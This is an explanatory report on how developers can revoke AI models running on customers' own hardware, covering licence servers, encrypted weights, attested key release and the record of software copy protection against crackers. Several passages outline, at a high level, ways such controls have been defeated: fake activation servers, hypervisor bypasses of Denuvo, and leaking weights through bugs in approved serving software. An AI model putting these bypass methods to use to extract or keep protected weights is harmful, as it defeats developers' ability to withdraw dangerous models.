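# Technical mechanisms for revoking AI models deployed on customer hardware

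## What does it take to switch off a model that runs on someone else's machine?

Revoking an AI model means ending a customer's ability to use a model that the developer has already delivered. This is hardly an issue for most commercial models, because they stay on machines run by the developer or its cloud partner. The customer sends a request to a server, which sends back only the answer. The developer can cut off one customer by closing their account, or cut off every customer at once by taking the model off the servers, perhaps after finding a dangerous flaw.

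Some customers, such as banks, hospitals and defence agencies, hold data that laws or internal rules keep inside their own buildings, so they want the model to run there. A developer that agrees has to hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A large model has many billions of weights, but they are stored as files, and the software that runs them is easy to get. Mistral AI's *Self-Deployment*, a guide for customers with their own infrastructure, recommends vLLM, a freely available serving program, and names two alternatives. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough graphics processors (GPUs) can therefore run the model. The customer's copy will keep working even if the developer wipes its own servers.

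In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that customers are pressing AI laboratories to deliver increasingly valuable models onto infrastructure the customers control, and that once the weights leave a laboratory's data centre, it has no technical way to enforce the contract. Technical revocation is intended to give laboratories a way to enforce it.

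### Three acts of revocation

"Switching off" a delivered model covers three separate acts, and a mechanism can manage one of them while doing nothing for the others.

The easiest way to switch off a model is probably to stop it from starting again. The software needs something from the developer each time it launches, such as approval from a licence server, and the developer declines to provide it. A licence server is a service that software must get permission from before it runs or continues to run. Blocking new starts doesn't stop a copy that is already running, and a well-kept server can go a long time between restarts.

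To stop copies that are already running, the developer needs a control that keeps working after launch. Typically, the software checks for approval at intervals and halts the model if none arrives. Permission that expires at a set time unless the developer renews it is called a lease. Choosing how long the model may run without approval is difficult because a short limit lets brief network faults cause outages, while a long one gives a customer who has stopped paying weeks of free use.

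Copies of the model's files also remain on disks and in backups, where the developer cannot delete them. The developer can make these copies useless by encrypting them in advance and later withholding the key, but this has no effect on any unencrypted copy that already exists.

### Keys, sealed hardware and signed evidence

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can unscramble it. If the weights are encrypted, the developer only has to control the key, which fits on one line of text, and the customer can store and copy the hundreds of gigabytes of scrambled weights at will. But a processor cannot compute with scrambled weights. Fortanix, a key-management company that sells a remedy for this problem, points out that a running model's weights normally sit unencrypted in GPU memory, where anyone with administrative access to the host machine can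 take them. A customer who receives the key in the ordinary way can therefore read the weights and keep them.

This has led to interest in the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to read or alter. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks other software from reading it. A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, is called a confidential virtual machine, and recent NVIDIA GPUs have a matching mode. Cloud companies sell this technology as "confidential computing", mostly to reassure customers that the cloud operator cannot see their data. For revocation, the TEE instead protects the developer's secret on the customer's machine. Pogorelec's article quotes an executive at OPAQUE, the company behind a draft standard for this use called the Weight Custody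 Manifest (WCM), as saying that "WCM protects the model from the customer."

A remote developer still has to verify that a request for the key comes from a real TEE and not from a program imitating one. Remote attestation lets the developer check this using signed evidence from the chip about which software is running in its TEE. Phala, a confidential-computing company, describes the evidence as a hardware signature combined with a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and configuration inside the TEE, and says it can include a fresh challenge so that nobody can replay an old answer. The chip signs the evidence with its own secret attestation key. If the evidence matches what the developer approved, a service called a key broker releases the key that decrypts the weights only to that TEE.

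### Who holds which lever

Such a deployment involves at least five parties. The model provider owns the weights and sets the conditions for decrypting them. The customer uses the model, and the operator runs the physical machines. The chip maker builds the trusted execution environment (TEE) and vouches for its signatures, which the key broker checks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a design guide for running proprietary models on customers' premises, specifies what each party controls and what it must not see. For example, the operator must never get unencrypted weights, and the provider must not have access to the customer's stored data or logs.

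In self-hosting, the model runs on hardware the customer controls, and the customer and the operator are usually the same organisation. NVIDIA acknowledges that confidential computing cannot stop the operator from powering the machine off, blocking its network or refusing to launch the software. The customer can therefore always turn the model off. The provider, however, wants it off when the customer wants it on, and does not control the machine's power.

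The location of the key broker affects how easily a provider can revoke a model. Fortanix offers its key store either as an online service or as equipment on the customer's premises. A broker on the premises can release keys without an internet connection, which suits a secretive customer. But if the provider later decides to withhold the keys, it has to get that instruction to equipment in the customer's building.

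How strong a revocation mechanism must be depends on the customer. A cooperative customer deletes the model when the provider asks, and mostly needs help finding every copy. A careless or hacked customer means no harm, but forgets a backup or lets an intruder copy the disks. Encryption helps a lot here, because the stolen files are unreadable without the key. A hostile customer intends to keep the model, and has the machine, time to work on it, and perhaps the backing of a laboratory or government. Customers can also change. A provider chooses its mechanism when it signs the contract, but may need it years later, against new owners or after a sanctions order.

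Revocation can fail in three ways. One is extraction, which means obtaining a readable copy of the protected weights or of the key that decrypts them. Extraction defeats all three acts of revocation at once, because the copy runs on any suitable machine without permission. Attestation is also vulnerable to extraction. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an intact chip or from an attacker who has extracted the signing key from one.

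A machine that is offline cannot receive an order to stop the model or check in with the model's maker. Customers may have legitimate reasons to run a model offline. Some buy self-hosted models precisely because their sites are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside network connection, and they cannot use a model that stops working without a signal from its maker.

The simplest way for revocation to fail is for the customer to refuse it, by ignoring the instruction, blocking the update that would carry it out, or turning away the technician. Any mechanism that relies on the customer doing something is vulnerable to refusal. A mechanism that requires the provider to keep doing something, such as renewing a lease, is much less vulnerable, provided the customer cannot extract the weights or tamper with the check.

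### Who delivers models to customers' premises in 2026

"On premises" covers arrangements that differ greatly in how a model can be switched off, and three of them are easy to confuse. Openly published weights cannot be revoked. Anyone can download them, no account links a copy to its holder, and removing the download page affects only people who have not yet downloaded them.

A single-tenant service lies at the opposite end: the vendor or its partner runs machines reserved for one customer. Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models for businesses, sells one called Model Vault. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes how the service now uses confidential computing to hide customers' prompts even from Cohere. This does not change who can stop the model. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the infrastructure operator can still stop or restart the environment,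 a residual risk for the customer but the ability that revocation requires.

The largest American laboratories have chosen a variant of this. When Google announced on-premises delivery for Gemini 2.5 Pro, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supported it for their latest models. In December 2026 both began to offer models inside customers' data centres through AI Factories, a product of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026), the customer supplies space and electricity, and AWS supplies and operates the machines. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) adds that each installation stays tied to a parent AWS region for management. Because the customer doesn't run the machines, an ordinary dispute would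 end the way it does in the cloud. If the customer locked AWS staff out of the building, the protection would have to come from the hardware.

Several companies sell self-hosted models, which run on machines the customer controls, but the vendors differ a lot in how much control they keep. Cohere keeps little, judging by its public instructions. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, customers buy their own servers or rent them from a cloud provider, and they can isolate the model from any network. They use a licence key to download the software packages that contain the model. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* then allows them to copy the packages anywhere, including to air-gapped sites. The documented check therefore happens when the customer downloads the model. Cohere can refuse a former customer the next version, but the instructions describe nothing that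 would stop the customer from starting the version it already has. To prevent that, Cohere would have to rely on its contract.

Mistral's arrangement appears similar from the outside. Mistral AI's *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS* describes two versions of its assistant that Mistral manages and a self-hosted version that runs entirely in the customer's environment. For customers who want only the models, Mistral recommends vLLM, the general-purpose serving software already mentioned. Customers can inspect and modify vLLM, so it is a poor place to put a revocation mechanism.

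Deepgram, which sells speech recognition and synthesis, runs a licence server. In a typical self-hosted installation, Deepgram's components contact that server to validate themselves and the models, and to report usage such as the length of the audio. They do not send the audio itself. Deepgram also sells a version that never connects to its servers, but only through Amazon SageMaker, so it runs on Amazon's machines and the customer subscribes and pays through an AWS account.

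ElevenLabs, another speech company, relies on sealed hardware, but it mentions confidential computing only for servers. *Enterprise voice AI, deployed locally* describes an on-premises product for servers with confidential computing and a separate on-device product for offline use in things like cars and wearables. Both are in early access, with first releases expected in the first half of 2026. According to *On-prem deployment for enterprise voice AI*, outside connectivity is optional, and ElevenLabs offers to work out fully isolated installations case by case. A speech model built into a car would be especially hard to revoke, because it has to work without a signal, such as in a tunnel, and may spend a decade with owners who have never heard of ElevenLabs.

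Google's offering comes closest to a working off switch on a customer's own machine. Google delivers Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), its cloud software for customers' own sites, in a connected and an air-gapped form. For the connected form, Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes the customer responsible for buying and maintaining the hardware, while Google supplies and manages the software. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* prescribes one exact Dell server, open connections to Google's and Intel's attestation services, Google's own time servers and a visit from a Google technician. The model runs in confidential virtual machines that maintain a heartbeat with Google. If the heartbeat is interrupted for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google presents this as a security check, but it could presumably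 also stop a customer's model by choosing not to answer the heartbeat, which would block new starts as well as running copies. Whether Google can also disable stored copies depends on who holds the decryption key. This control may come with limits on which models Google is willing to ship, since the only one listed is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already on the platform when SiliconANGLE (2025) described it in August 2025.

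A heartbeat cannot reach the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that the product needs no connection to Google and that software arrives on a portable drive. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that the product was authorized for US government Secret and Top Secret missions.

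Google's partner Cirrascale sells Gemini on a single air-gapped server, and its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the safeguards in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model is held only in volatile memory, so cutting the power erases it. Tampering shuts the server down and sets a marker that requires the owner to send it back. New versions arrive over a brief private connection or, for customers who allow no connection, in a replacement server. Driggers did not explain how a server that never connects gets its model back after a power cut. Whatever restores the model for an honest customer might also restore it for one Google has cut off. The article also says that physical possession of the server gives no access to the model, but the threat model published by NVIDIA, which makes the server's GPUs, lists physical attack among the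 things confidential computing does not protect against.

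## How well have licence servers and copy protection held up against determined crackers?

Software companies were trying to switch off programs on other people's computers long before anyone sold AI models, and they usually use a licence server to do it. Deepgram's licence server for self-hosted speech models is the same type as those used for engineering and office software.

To activate a licence, the customer enters a key, which the software sends to the server with a fingerprint of the machine, typically derived from the serial numbers of its parts. If the licence is valid and has not reached its machine limit, the server records the fingerprint and sends back an approval, which the software stores. Because the approval matches only that fingerprint, someone who copies the program to a second computer must activate it again, and the server can refuse.

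Companies with many occasional users often buy floating licences. If two hundred engineers share fifty licences, each engineer's program checks one out when it starts and returns it when it closes. Once all fifty are in use, the next engineer has to wait for someone to return one. The server that counts the licences usually runs on the customer's network and follows a licence file signed by the vendor. This suits sites without an internet connection, but it gives the customer control of the server that enforces the limit.

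Many programs then repeat the request at intervals of minutes or months. If no reply comes, the program normally keeps working for a grace period. To revoke a licence, the vendor marks it as cancelled on the server. The software stops at the next check-in or, if the customer has cut the connection, at the end of the grace period. In theory, this blocks new starts and halts copies already running.

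### The check is code on the customer's machine

A licence server can refuse permission to run a program, but the customer's computer has to enforce the refusal. A few lines of the program check the server's reply and either let the program continue or stop it. The customer controls the computer and can change those lines, and the rest of the program works just as well without them.

Attackers have bypassed licence servers in two ways. They edit the program so that it continues whatever the server replies, or they give it a fake server that always approves. Vendors can defeat a simple fake by having the real server sign its replies with a secret key. But the code that verifies the signature is also on the customer's machine, so the attacker can edit that code instead. Vendors respond by scattering copies of the check through the program, scrambling the code to make it hard to follow, and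 adding further checks that detect edits. These measures can extend the attack from an afternoon to months, but a patient enough attacker can still succeed.

A sturdier design makes the server supply something the program needs, such as the key to decrypt half of its code. An attacker who deletes the licence check still can't run the encrypted half, and can't build a working fake server without knowing the key.

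Encrypting software and giving the key only to paying customers works well against people who never had a licence. It works much less well against former customers, who may have saved the key while they were paying, or saved the decrypted code from the computer's memory. Revoking a model mostly means cutting off former customers, so the key would have to stay inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where they cannot read it.

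A vendor can also permanently run part of the software on its own server, as makers of online multiplayer games do. This is hard to crack because that part never reaches the customer. For a language model, though, it would mean sending data to the developer for every answer, which customers who self-host are trying to avoid.

### Dongles, floating licences and fake activation servers

Makers of expensive engineering and music software have long shipped dongles, small plug-in devices that the program must detect before it runs. The simplest dongles give fixed replies, which an attacker can record and imitate in software. Better ones hold a secret key that never leaves the device, or do part of the program's calculation themselves. These are much harder to imitate, so attackers tend to modify the program to run without the dongle. A dongle needs no network, so it suits air-gapped sites. But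 to revoke the licence, the vendor has to get the dongle back, and a hostile customer won't return it.

Microsoft's Key Management Service (KMS) is vulnerable because customers run the activation server themselves. Copies of Windows and Office on a large organisation's network activate against that organisation's server instead of contacting Microsoft individually. Each activation lasts 180 days, and computers try to renew it every seven. Programs that imitate a KMS server have circulated for more than a decade, and frequent renewal does not stop them because they approve every request.

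Floating-licence managers such as FlexNet, common in engineering firms, are vulnerable in a similar way. An attacker can alter the component that reads the signed licence file, or make another machine look like the one named in the file.

Vendors still use licence servers and copy protection, and large companies still pay for software, probably because of legal risk rather than technical barriers. A company with ten thousand computers has good reasons not to install a fake activation server, because auditors or disgruntled former employees could expose it and a court could seize its assets. The vendor mostly needs the software to keep an accurate count, so that honest customers notice when they exceed what they bought.

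Business software is a poor test of how long a check survives against determined crackers, because companies that break one have no reason to announce it. Games are a better test, because pirates publish their results and fans keep lists of which games have been cracked and when.

### Denuvo from 2014 to 2026

Denuvo Anti-Tamper is copy protection for PC games, sold by an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto. It is much stronger than a simple yes-or-no check. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes hardware fingerprints, activation limits and periodic contact with Denuvo's servers. Denuvo also runs parts of the game's code inside a scrambled layer, so a cracker can't simply remove the protection and keep the game. The article gives enough dates to work out how long the protection lasted.

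| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Crackers needed about a month to break the first version, which was unusually long at the time |
| 2016 | An upgraded version held for about a year and a half |
| 2017 | Crackers recovered, and cracks on release day became normal again |
| 2018 | A new layer of scrambling raised the work to weeks or months per game |
| 2019 | Crackers broke that version fully |
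| 2020 to 2025 | Apparently only two people were still cracking Denuvo, and most games stayed uncracked |
| From December 2025 | A new method got around the protection without removing it |

Denuvo's record was respectable until the end of 2025. Its engineers could restore the protection with an update, and very few people had the skill and patience to crack it again. The long period with few cracks after 2020 seems to have depended heavily on that shortage, which made the protection fragile.

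In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a documented, working demonstration of a Denuvo bypass for the game Persona 5 Royal. It used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls the operating system's view of the hardware. Denuvo's checks run as part of an ordinary application, so they get information about the machine only through the layers below. HotHardware explains that the hypervisor intercepts the checks and returns false "successful" answers. Pirates call this a bypass rather than a crack because it leaves the game mostly intact and gives the protection false information from outside, whereas a crack changes the game's code to remove or disable the protection.

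Other groups adapted the method within weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's history, crackers bypassed the protection on Resident Evil Requiem one hour after release, and DSOGaming reported a bypass for Pragmata the day before the game came out. By late April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*, pirates were reporting that every Denuvo game had been cracked or bypassed. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* notes that the pirates' claim leaves out virtual-reality games. Even so, the new attack made years of work on scrambling irrelevant in about five months because it didn't require crackers to unscramble anything.

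This kind of bypass could also threaten a licence check on an AI model, because a customer who owns a server controls every layer beneath the vendor's software, including any hypervisor. Gamers who used the bypass had to switch off Windows security features and trust a stranger's software with complete control of their computers, and some pirate distributors refused to carry the early versions for that reason. A company with its own engineers would face much less of that risk, because it could write its own version and run it on an isolated machine.

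### Online checks every fourteen days

Irdeto promised updated Denuvo protection in March 2026. The next month, players reportedly found that three games from the publisher 2K (NBA 2K25, NBA 2K26 and Marvel's Midnight Suns) required periodic online authorization. Denuvo had previously activated a game once, at first launch, and the activation lasted until the hardware or software changed. According to VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*, these games now use an authorization token that expires after fourteen days, and they will not load again until the player goes online to get a new one. Notebookcheck credits the discovery to a developer of the hypervisor bypass.

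The change is a step towards the sturdier design, because the game now depends on something that only Denuvo's server can issue. According to Tom's Hardware's report on the new checks, the hypervisor cannot imitate the exchange because the reply has to come from the real server, but someone who fully cracks the game could remove the code that performs the check. Full cracks were still appearing, and the best-known cracker, voices38, released five on a single day in September 2026 (Sobiraj, 2026, *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*). Bypasses for all five games had long been available, but players still wanted the full cracks because they work without a hypervisor.

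The fourteen-day check therefore blocks the easier attack but not the harder one. It may still be worth having for a publisher, since Sobiraj thinks few people can remove Denuvo. An AI developer has less reason to rely on such a check, because a customer who wants to keep a model needs the help of only one of those people.

Online check-ins can lock out paying customers who have poor connections or travel with a handheld computer, and everyone loses access if Denuvo's servers fail for long enough. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) argues that copy protection almost never brings in enough extra sales to justify annoying paying customers. Google's confidential virtual machines for Gemini shut down after thirty minutes without contact, a far stricter limit than 2K's. Such a limit is more practical for a bank with a staffed data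 centre than for someone playing a game on a train.

### The lawsuit over 26 games

On 14 September 2026 the company behind Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 in a federal court in California over cracks for 26 games, ranging from FIFA 20 to Resident Evil Requiem (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). The company owns no copyright in the games, so it relied on the American law against breaking digital locks. It asked for damages and for an order that would also cover future games. The list of games was already out of date, because voices38 had released more cracks in the preceding weeks.

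The company behind Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 without knowing their real identity. It had linked a Discord user ID, a Reddit account and seven profiles on the game store Steam to the cracker. According to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026), voices38 responded on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal".

The first visible effect of Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38 was on DenuvOwO, a group that had released bypasses for more than 60 games. It disbanded within two weeks, although Denuvo had not sued it. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, attributes the decision to the lawsuit, and TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member cited legal action as a concern. The threat of a court case evidently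 deterred people whom the protection itself had failed to stop, but it did not eliminate their method. A forum user quoted by Sobiraj suspected that every release contained the bypass's source code, in which case others could continue the work without much difficulty.

Denuvo's company has struggled to identify the game cracker voices38. Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, told the company that they could not share user data without legal backing, and Discord did not answer (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions*). The court then allowed subpoenas, but by late November they had not revealed a name, and one of the linked Steam accounts had disappeared on the day the court approved them (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*). The company has asked for another 90 days and is now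 looking at email providers, internet providers, a private file-sharing site and cryptocurrency addresses.

### What a few weeks of protection are worth

Game publishers can tolerate protection that eventually fails, because most of a game's sales come soon after release. William Volckmann's *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, a peer-reviewed study in *Entertainment Computing*, estimates how much the timing of a crack matters. It covers 86 games released on Steam with Denuvo between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

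Publishers rarely disclose sales, so Volckmann inferred them. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that he combined the number of new Steam reviews with the average number of active players, using the player counts only for single-player games. He then compared these figures over time in cracked and uncracked games. This comparison would mislead if crackers targeted bestsellers first. Volckmann looked for features that predicted an early crack, including price and user ratings, and found none, so he treated the timing as random.

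Once a crack appeared, a game lost about 19 percent of its revenue in each following week, so the total loss depends on how much revenue is still to come. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives estimates of about 20 percent of revenue for a crack in the release week, 5 percent for one after six weeks, and close to nothing after twelve. The 5 percent figure implies that roughly a quarter of the revenue is still to come after six weeks, since 19 percent of a quarter is about 5 percent. heise's *Games* reports an average loss of 15 percent and a median loss of 20 percent across the first twelve weeks.

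These estimates rely on reviews and player counts, which are a rough substitute for sales. Every game in the sample also had Denuvo, so comparing them can't show how many buyers stayed away because of it. But the estimates fit what publishers do. TechSpot notes that Ubisoft, EA, Square Enix and others use Denuvo for the launch period and remove it some months later. Volckmann saw little justification for keeping it beyond three months.

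Protection on a model has to last much longer than protection on a game. A game publisher loses almost nothing if its game is cracked in week forty, but if a customer breaks the protection on a model in week forty, the developer's attempt to revoke it in week fifty fails. The protection has to hold for as long as the customer has the files, even after revocation. Updates don't help much either, because a customer who plans to keep the model can decline them and take their time cracking the old version.

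This arguably overstates the problem if the developer cares only about lost fees. Models lose commercial value quickly as better ones appear, and a customer who cracks a two-year-old model may have something no better than a free download, so protection that lasts a year or two could be enough. Dangerous models are a greater concern. Suppose the developer withdraws a model after discovering that it gives real help with cyberattacks. An old copy remains just as capable, and it stays dangerous until defenders have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit.

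The other hopeful argument is that the attackers would be known customers. Denuvo's company has spent months trying to identify one cracker, whereas an AI developer has signed contracts with its customers and can usually find their offices. If a lawsuit against someone else was enough to break up DenuvOwO, a hospital or a bank would presumably be easier to deter. Such customers also want updates and support, which an unlicensed copy would not get.

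That seems right for most customers, but a state-backed laboratory or a company under sanctions may not care what a foreign court decides. Such a customer can also pay for cracking, whereas voices38 makes do with cryptocurrency donations and still cracks several games a month. It also has no reason to publish the result. Denuvo's company learns about each crack because people pirate games to share them. A customer that keeps running a model inside its own data centre shares nothing, so the developer may never find out that the revocation failed.

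### A licence check around readable weights

The makers of the protections described above worked hard to entangle them with the program. A licence check placed around an unencrypted weights file is much weaker than Denuvo because an attacker doesn't have to break it. An engineer can load the weights into a different program that has no licence check, such as vLLM, and run the model even if the vendor's software refuses to start.

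A vendor can make copied weights less convenient to use by choosing an unusual file format or model design. An engineer would then have to work out how the weights fit together, but could do so by studying the vendor's own software, which must contain that information and sits on the same machine. This might take days or weeks of skilled work, but it's unlikely to take the year and a half that Denuvo's copy protection lasted at its best.

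The check is still useful for ordinary business. It stops a customer who forgot to renew, catches a department that runs more copies than the company paid for, and gives the vendor usage figures for billing. Nobody moves the weights to another program by accident, so a customer who keeps using them that way does so deliberately, which could matter in a later dispute.

This kind of protection may well be enough for a vendor that sells a modest speech model by subscription. It would be much less useful to a developer that might need to withdraw a dangerous model, because most of the customers it stops would have deleted the weights if asked.

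## How do encrypted weights and attested hardware let a developer withhold a model?

Attested key release is meant to stop a customer from moving the weights to a program that has no licence check. The developer delivers the weights encrypted and gives the key only to an approved trusted execution environment (TEE) on the customer's machine, so no other program can use the weights.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so the weights would never have to be decrypted, but it is far too slow for a large language model. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times, with a small network taking minutes to read handwritten digits.

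### One start-up, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to start a model on its own server. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps, and *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains some of the cryptography.

Before delivery, the developer builds a guest image, which is everything the virtual machine will contain: an operating system, the program that serves the model, and a small program that collects attestation evidence. It records the image's measurement, the fingerprint that the hospital's chip will later report. It also encrypts the weights and writes a release policy that lists the software and hardware the developer accepts. The image contains no secrets, because the hospital could take it apart and find them.

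The hospital copies the encrypted weights to its storage, switches its processor and GPUs into confidential mode, and boots the image as a confidential virtual machine. The server is now running the developer's software but has no usable model.

The GPUs lie outside the TEE that the main processor creates (Red Hat, 2026), so each one has to support confidential computing, supply its own signed evidence, and set up an encrypted connection to the processor's TEE. Without that connection, the weights would travel to the GPU in readable form.

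The virtual machine then requests the key. The verification service returns a nonce, a single-use random number that serves as the fresh challenge. The virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and GPUs, adds the measurement of its software, and binds all of it to the nonce.

The virtual machine also creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The public key goes into the signed evidence, and the private key stays inside the TEE.

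Next, the verifier traces the signatures back to the chip makers' certificates, confirms the nonce, checks for revoked certificates and compares the measurements with the policy. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires a refusal even if the virtual machine differs from the approved build only in its number of virtual processors.

If everything matches, the key broker encrypts the model's key with the public key from the evidence and sends it to the virtual machine. Only that virtual machine can decrypt the key. It then decrypts the weights in its protected memory, passes them to the GPUs through the encrypted connection, and starts answering the hospital's questions. The developer never sees the questions or the answers.

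### Where the developer can refuse

The developer can block a start-up by changing what the key broker will accept. The changes differ mainly in how many customers they affect.

| Change | What can no longer start |
|---|---|
| Disable one customer's key | That customer's copies, if each customer has its own key |
| Remove a software version from the approved list | Every copy that uses this version |
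| Require newer firmware | Copies on machines that the customer has not updated |
| Take the broker offline | Every copy that depends on this broker |

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when someone needs to decrypt the weights. The developer would then have to approve each start, so a customer would lose access even if the developer forgot to revoke it.

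None of this stops a copy that is already running. The virtual machine already has the key and the readable weights, so it no longer needs the broker. In NVIDIA's acceptance test for a disabled key, the failure happens "during boot or startup". The broker's log shows the developer when the copy last started, but not whether it is still running.

The refusal takes effect when something forces a restart, such as a power cut, a crash or a firmware update. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, changing a measured component stops the release of keys until someone reviews and approves the new measurement. A customer cut off by the developer therefore can't update such a component and restart the model. But the customer could leave the server unchanged, keep it behind a firewall and connect it to backup power, which might keep the model running for many months.

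To stop a running copy, the developer has to build a limit into the guest image. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2025) describes an image with an expiry date or a maximum number of answers, after which the virtual machine shuts itself down. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest similarly requires the software to renew its permission, which raises the problem of who controls the clock.

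Such a limit resembles the licence checks that crackers have removed for decades, but attestation makes it much harder to remove. If the customer edits the check, the image's measurement changes and the broker withholds the key. The customer would have to change the software after it has received the key, which would require breaking into the TEE.

### Whom NVIDIA's design trusts

NVIDIA publishes one version of its reference architecture for confidential virtual machines and another for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. It last updated the Kubernetes version in June 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions*. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a working product based on the design, a Fortanix system that NVIDIA validated on Dell servers with AMD processors and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Fortanix software handles both attestation and the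 release of keys in this system.

Besides the model provider, the customer and the operator, NVIDIA's design includes a key-release authority, which maintains the list of approved measurements and configures the key broker. NVIDIA trusts this authority to enforce the policy but by default gives it no administrative access to the servers. With that access, the authority could boot an altered image and then approve it. NVIDIA also withholds the model's keys from the company that supplies the confidential-computing software, unless that company runs the key service.

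These arrangements protect against a server administrator who tries to read the virtual machine's memory, an intruder who copies the disks, and ordinary debugging tools. NVIDIA lists several things they do not protect against:

- flaws in the software that runs the model inside the TEE
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through the timing of memory accesses
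- physical attack on the machine
- a malicious image from the model provider, or an application that logs the customer's data

The last item is mainly the customer's concern. Each of the other four could give a hostile customer a way to get the weights, and customers are unusually well placed to try them because they own the hardware and send the model its requests. NVIDIA's *Introduction* says that the provider "retains exclusive control of model weights" on the customer's premises. That is a fair description if the threat is a dishonest employee using normal administrative tools, but it is too strong if the threat is the customer itself, which can give a laboratory the server and as much time as it needs.

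Outsiders also have difficulty checking the GPU's part of the protection, because NVIDIA's technology is proprietary and lacks public specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct how it works from scattered information. A developer that relies on the technology must largely trust NVIDIA's claims about the security of the GPU, where most of the computation with the weights takes place.

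### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) as a developer preview in September 2026. It uses the same exchange between a TEE and a key broker, but adds a standard format for the conditions for releasing a key, so that different companies' software can apply them.

A signed file called the manifest identifies the weights and sets the conditions for releasing their decryption key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains that the manifest lists the accepted measurements of the serving software and the evidence that the hardware must supply. Both the model's builder and a custodian, which runs the key-release service, sign the manifest. If a customer adds the measurement of its own altered software to the list, both signatures become invalid.

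The broker has to know beforehand which manifest to trust, because a customer could write a new manifest and add valid signatures using two keys of its own. In OPAQUE's public example, the broker stores the identity of the genuine manifest and ignores any policy that arrives with a request.

The broker then encrypts the model's key with a temporary public key, as in the hospital's start-up, so that only the virtual machine that supplied the evidence can decrypt it. An intermediary that forwards another machine's evidence should receive only an encrypted key that it can't open.

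OPAQUE provides a public demonstration and a suite of 91 tests. In the demonstration, a request with the approved measurement receives a key, and one with a changed measurement is refused with a stated reason. But the attestation evidence is synthetic and the key is a placeholder. Pogorelec notes that the broker and the supposedly protected software both run in a single ordinary Python process, without a TEE.

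The 91 tests, which OPAQUE divides into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, have similar limits. They cover signatures, the conditions for releasing a key, custody while the model runs, and the records that link a modified model to its original. They use made-up root certificates in place of the chip makers', and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, so a broker could pass all 91 and still accept forged GPU evidence. Siddique describes the run as a reference self-test and does not present it as independent certification.

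OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the protocol works with genuine chips, but weak evidence about hostile customers, because a cloud customer can't open the server. A developer would still need to test the exact machine it plans to put in the customer's building, including the GPU checks that the public suite leaves out.

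### Approved software can still leak the weights

A measurement identifies software but doesn't establish whether it is trustworthy. If the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, its measurement will still match and the broker will still release the key.

The weights are more likely to leak through a bug in the serving program than through an obvious export function, which would be easy to remove. The program accepts requests from the customer, and complicated programs sometimes mishandle a carefully malformed request in a way that lets the sender run commands. A customer who found such a bug could make the virtual machine read out its own weights and return them in pieces that look like answers. The attestation evidence would not reveal this, because the measurement records only the software that the machine loaded at startup.

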